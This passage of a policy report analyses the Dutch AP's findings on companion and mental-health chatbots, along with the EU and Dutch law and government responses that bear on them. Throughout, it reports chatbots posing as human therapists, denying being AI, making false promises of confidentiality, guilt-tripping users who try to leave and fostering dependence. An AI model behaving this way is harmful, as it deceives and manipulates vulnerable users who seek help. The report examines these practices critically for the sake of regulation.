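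Flourish shows that a product on the market can do some good. In the randomized trial *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over the semester in both the app group and the control group, but more steeply in the app group. Participants with the app used it about three and a half days a week, though the trial required only two. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, Flourish never tried to stop users from leaving, and it sold no premium extras at the time. One app is too little to prove that these facts are connected, but it suggests that a chatbot can be useful without the features the AP objected to. By contrast, Slingshot AI launched its therapy chatbot in August 2025 after a test with 50,000 users but without a randomized trial of benefits or harms, according to Bockting and colleagues.

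Pim Haselager, a professor at Radboud University who studies the social implications of AI, said in response to the AP's report that chatbots can supplement therapy but not replace it. Most of the users in MIND's survey seem to agree, since 64% called AI a good supplement to professional care and only 8% a good replacement. The trials so far are consistent with chatbots being a useful supplement, but they barely test whether chatbots can replace therapy, because Heinz and colleagues compared their chatbot with a waiting list, not a therapist. For some patients, a waiting list is also the realistic alternative to a chatbot. Of the roughly 40 people in MIND's survey who were waiting for care, 54% had already talked to AI about their problems.

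## The AP's legal conclusions and the government's response

The AP concluded that users must be able to recognise AI, that apps must be open about what they do with sensitive data, and that chatbots in mental health care need more research. It noted that European law had just banned some forms of manipulative AI. Only some of this was law when RAN 4 came out. Aleid Wolfsen, the AP's chair, told DutchNews.nl that privacy law already required openness about sensitive data, and that the AI rules would "soon" require apps to make clear that users were dealing with AI.

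| The AP's point | Legal status in February 2025 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Users must be able to recognise AI | Future duty under the AI Act | Duty since 2 August 2026 |
| Apps must be open about sensitive data | Duty under the GDPR | Unchanged |
| Apps may not manipulate users in ways that cause significant harm | Ban under the AI Act since 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but the Dutch law giving regulators powers was still a draft in June 2026 |
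| Researchers should study chatbots in mental health care | Recommendation | The government reported no specific research in August 2025 |

The AI Act's ban on manipulation took effect ten days before the AP published RAN 4, but the one conversation the report includes dates from October 2024. The AP therefore could not have treated what its testers saw that autumn as a breach of the Act. The important question is whether the same behaviour would be illegal today.

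### Manipulation and significant harm

Article 5 of the AI Act contains two bans that could apply to these apps. Under the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to establish that:

1. the app uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. these aim to distort, or do distort, someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. the person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
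4. this causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A "therapist" chatbot that says it is human probably meets the first condition. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the European Commission's guidelines tie "purposefully" to the product's intended use, not the developer's intent. A company therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the model generated the false claim on its own. The next two conditions are met if a user follows advice only because they think it comes from a trained person.

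Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the advice. A breathing exercise from a fake therapist is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a schedule for coming off antidepressants might. Because likely harm is enough, a regulator would not have to wait until someone was hurt, and a conversation test could provide part of the evidence. Dependence would be much harder to bring under the ban. A companion that guilt-trips users who say goodbye is using a manipulative technique, but keeping them for another minute or two is not significant harm. The regulator would have to show what months of this do to people, and the research so far is not good enough for that.

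The second ban covers apps that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique the apps use. Like the first, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Teenagers clearly fall under it. According to the Sciences Po and BEUC analysis, loneliness and grief do not, although lonely people are an obvious market for companion apps. The general ban on manipulation still protects them, which limits the effect of the omission.

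The same analysis is inconsistent about psychological harm. Its summary says that the significant-harm requirement often excludes such harm, and recommends that the Act recognise it without a "prerequisite of physical harm". But the detailed discussion says the ban covers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. The detailed discussion is more convincing, because Article 5 does not mention physical harm. The ban is hard to apply to psychological harm because the harm must be "significant" and it is difficult to prove that an app caused someone's decline.

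### The duty to disclose AI

The disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned, although the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July, postponed other parts of the Act. The amendments left most of the transparency rules unchanged, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The main delay gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, as EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains.

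The chatbot's provider must tell users that they are dealing with AI, whether or not the system counts as high-risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The duty does not apply where this is already obvious, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. A company could argue that this exception covers its app because nobody downloads an "AI companion" by mistake. That argument is fair for a character such as a cartoon wizard but weak for a chatbot that is presented as a therapist with an ordinary name and insists that it is real.

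The law is less clear when an app displays a notice but its character then denies being AI. Article 50 requires clear information by the first interaction at the latest, but it does not expressly require the character to answer truthfully later in the conversation. A regulator could reasonably say that the denial cancels the notice. Companion chatbots were still claiming to be human in November 2026, three months after the duty took effect, so the question is likely to arise if the same characters are available in Europe.

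### Health data and consent

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and must tell people clearly how it uses their data. It may not process health data unless an exception applies, such as the user's explicit consent. According to Privacy First, young people talk to chatbots about school stress, insecurity and mental or physical complaints. A user who types that they have stopped taking their antidepressants has shared health data, even if the app didn't ask about their health.

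Wolfsen's remark about sensitive data was more a reminder of the law than a finding. *In het kort* criticised the apps for being unclear about their use of AI, but gave no results on how they handled data. Later evidence suggests the reminder was justified. For example, Hengesbach and Winters recorded false promises of confidentiality on Character.AI, which would mislead a European user about matters the GDPR requires companies to explain.

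The Sciences Po and BEUC analysis goes further and questions whether people in distress can give valid consent at all. This is a good objection to using their conversations to train a model, which they may not understand and do not need, but a poor one to processing a message to answer it. If distress made all consent invalid, an app that relied on consent could not lawfully help the people it was made for. Asking for separate consent for each purpose would solve much of the problem.

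Children under 16 need a parent's permission where an app relies on consent. The Sciences Po and BEUC testers tried to sign up with an age below each app's limit. Character.AI and My AI rejected the sign-up but accepted the same email address with a higher age. Replika blocked the address, and clearing the browser data did not remove the block.

### Italy's action against Replika

The Replika case also shows what a privacy regulator can do. The Italian authority, the Garante, blocked the app in February 2023 and fined its maker, Luka, €5 million in May 2025. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check ages properly.

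The GDPR applies to companies outside Europe that offer services to people there, so it applied to Luka, an American company. The AP could in principle bring a similar case against an app with Dutch users. But the Italian case took more than two years from the ban to the fine, and none of the three grounds concerned what the chatbot said to a user in distress or how it kept people attached.

The later test by Sciences Po and BEUC found that Replika had strong guardrails but still fostered dependency. The test doesn't establish whether the Italian case led to those guardrails, but it shows that an app can improve its age checks and crisis responses while keeping the design that worried the AP.

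### Crisis referral and medical-device law

The AP's finding on crisis referral has no matching legal duty, because none of the rules discussed so far expressly requires an app to refer a user in crisis to help. Article 5 bans certain techniques, and failing to give a helpline number is not a technique. An app that says it is AI can fully comply with Article 50 even if it ignores a suicidal message. The GDPR governs how the app handles that message as data, not the quality of its reply.

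Medical-device law requires manufacturers to control their product's risks and to have clinical evidence for it, so a therapy chatbot without a plan for suicidal users would be difficult to defend. However, the law applies only to products with a medical purpose, such as treating a disease. Gennari and Palmieri (2026) write in *AI Companions for Mental Health* that the manufacturer's stated purpose is decisive in doubtful cases in both the EU and the United States.

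A company that says its chatbot treats depression is selling a medical device, but if it says the same chatbot helps people feel calmer, it is probably selling a consumer product. Apps that claim to improve mental health, one of the AP's categories, could be either, while a companion app that makes no health claims is clearly not a medical device. Consumer law bans false claims that a product can cure an illness, but this ban also gives companies a reason to keep their claims vague.

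In *Taalmodellen grijpen altijd in*, the Utrecht psychiatrist van Dellen points out that clinicians can use generative AI in treatment only after it is approved as a medical device, by which time the model is often outdated. A free AI coach, by contrast, is legally a consumer product that its maker can update at any time. Van Dellen warns that nobody may be liable when such a chatbot fails a patient.

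Gennari and Palmieri want regulators to consider what a companion does as well as what its maker says it is for. This would remove the easiest way to avoid medical device rules, but it needs a threshold. Many people discuss their mental health with ChatGPT, and a test based only on use could turn every general-purpose chatbot into a medical device. Regulators could sensibly start with characters that a company itself offers as therapists, because their therapeutic function is part of the product.

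The medical-device rules already apply to any chatbot that counts as a medical device. The AI Act's extra requirements for high-risk products now start on 2 August 2028, according to Houthoff's *AI Act*.

### Dutch regulators and their powers

The Dutch cabinet proposed ten regulators for the AI Act on 20 April 2026, in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). The AP would supervise the transparency duties and nearly all the bans, including those on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability, with an exception for financial institutions. The health inspectorate, IGJ, would handle medical devices, and the AP and the digital infrastructure regulator, RDI, would coordinate.

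These regulators only get their powers under the AI Act once a Dutch implementing act is in force. The cabinet accepted that this would probably happen later than the AI Act prescribes, and stressed that companies must comply in the meantime. The implementing act was still a draft on 11 June 2026, when the financial regulator, the AFM, sent the government its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), an assessment of whether it could carry out the new tasks. The bill still had to go to the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, and through both houses of parliament. Dutch regulators therefore probably could not enforce the AI Act's disclosure duty when it took effect in August, and probably still cannot.

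The AP has also become more pessimistic about oversight powers, which it rated "on course" in RAN 4 but "insufficient progress" a year later.

Other laws partly fill the gap. The AP can enforce the GDPR, and the ACM can act when companies use algorithms to mislead consumers. A companion app that advertises a fake therapist, or hides its price until the middle of a conversation, might well be a case for the ACM.

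### The government's reply

On 23 April 2025, Barbara Kathmann, an MP for the green and social democratic alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, asked for a cabinet response to RAN 4, according to the agenda of the Commissie Digitale Zaken. Civil servants at the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) prepared one and coordinated it with the ministries of health, economic affairs and justice. Their note to the state secretary, *Kabinetsreactie op periodiek AP rapport AI/algoritme risico's (RAN4)* (2025), said the AP saw good steps but considered them insufficient, especially on new risks such as chatbots.

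The Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, Van Marum, replied on 21 August 2025 on behalf of an outgoing cabinet. Van Marum agreed that the privacy risks were large because chatbots invite people to share very personal information. The proposed remedies, however, have little to do with the apps the AP tested:

- **Documentation of AI models.** Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and inform companies that build on their models. This may help the maker of a companion app, but its users will never see it.
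- **Transparency from August 2026.** This does reach consumer apps. But the example Van Marum gave was the marking of AI-generated content, which is meant to be readable by machines. The duty to tell people that they are talking to AI would have been a much better answer to the AP.
- **Procurement terms.** The government can demand reliability and data protection when it buys or uses a chatbot. These terms do nothing for someone who downloads a virtual girlfriend from an app store.

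In response to the AP's call for research, Van Marum wrote in the letter that nobody was currently researching therapeutic guidance in mental health care specifically. Van Marum cited broader work instead, including a subsidised consortium of hospitals and a mental health institution that validates language models for use in care. This work is useful for chatbots that a hospital might adopt, but it will not show how companion apps affect people who use them at home, and Van Marum announced no study that would.

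The reply also offered nothing new on crisis referral. Mirjam Bikker, an MP for the Christian party ChristenUnie, came closer to that subject in September 2025, when she submitted written questions on suicide prevention and asked about the AP's call to adapt chatbots so that they cause less mental harm. Junior health minister Tielen answered in November that chatbots should comply with existing rules, and referred to a call by the AP and the ACM (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker*, 2025). That may not have been the call Bikker meant, since the two regulators' joint statement of 2 October was about customer service and came after she had submitted her questions.

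Tielen said the future regulator will be able to demand corrections from a chatbot's provider and, in some cases, take the product off the market. The minister also acknowledged that there was no specific policy on AI and suicide prevention yet, and promised to discuss the problem with organisations in that field.

### Whether current law is enough

Both ministers relied on existing rules. The draft implementing act does the same and, according to Conventus Law, adds no national requirements to the AI Act. This approach has some merit, because the rules on deception, manipulation and health data cover much of what the AP found, and regulators have barely applied them to companion apps. New rules would also need enforcement, which is currently the weakest part of the Dutch system.

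The European Parliament's research service takes a more neutral position. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) write that the EU has no specific law on AI companions, but that the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, may apply. The Digital Services Act, for example, imposes its strictest duties on very large platforms, so it is more relevant to a chatbot inside Snapchat than to a small companion app.

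Nunez Duffourc, Verhees and Gilbert think the gaps are real. Nunez Duffourc told Maastricht University that AI characters often escape safety checks because the law does not classify them as products, and that even where it does, clear standards and effective oversight are lacking. The three researchers think it is not enough to tell vulnerable users that they are talking to AI. They want risk assessments before a product enters the market, and chatbots that recognise when someone needs professional help and guide them to it.

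They also propose a "Good Samaritan AI", a separate system that monitors conversations and, when one becomes dangerous, warns the user or refers them to help. This would directly address the missing crisis referrals. It would also give a second system access to people's most private conversations, and that system would miss some of the danger, as Alongside's did. A duty to respond to explicit statements of suicidal intent would be easier to write into law and to test.

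The Sciences Po and BEUC analysis instead recommends using consumer law, through the planned Digital Fairness Act, to ban addictive features and AI that impersonates licensed professionals. The ban on impersonation seems easier to enforce, because a regulator could check for it in a few minutes without having to prove harm. The ban on addictive features would need a definition that distinguishes chatbots that manipulate users who try to say goodbye from chatbots people simply enjoy.

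On balance, the critics are right about crisis referral and about dependence that can't be shown to cause significant harm. They are less convincing when they suggest that the law hardly restricts these apps. The law already gives grounds to act against an app that lies about being human or about confidentiality, and the more urgent problem there is that nobody has done so.

### What the AP did next

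The AP returned to the subject a year later in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). It wrote that the use of AI for friendship and mental help seemed to have grown since its warning, and that there were probably more incidents than were visible. It also doubted whether the safety measures announced by companies such as OpenAI and Meta would solve the underlying problems. Its main conclusion was that children and teenagers still had too little protection from AI systems, including companion apps.

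The AP responded by following developments closely. It does not appear to have repeated its test or taken public action against any of the nine apps. In its other work on chatbots, the AP tested their voting advice and, in October 2025, joined the ACM in calling on organisations to let customers speak to a person (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP and ACM*, 2025). The two regulators said they would pay extra attention to customer-service chatbots in the following period.
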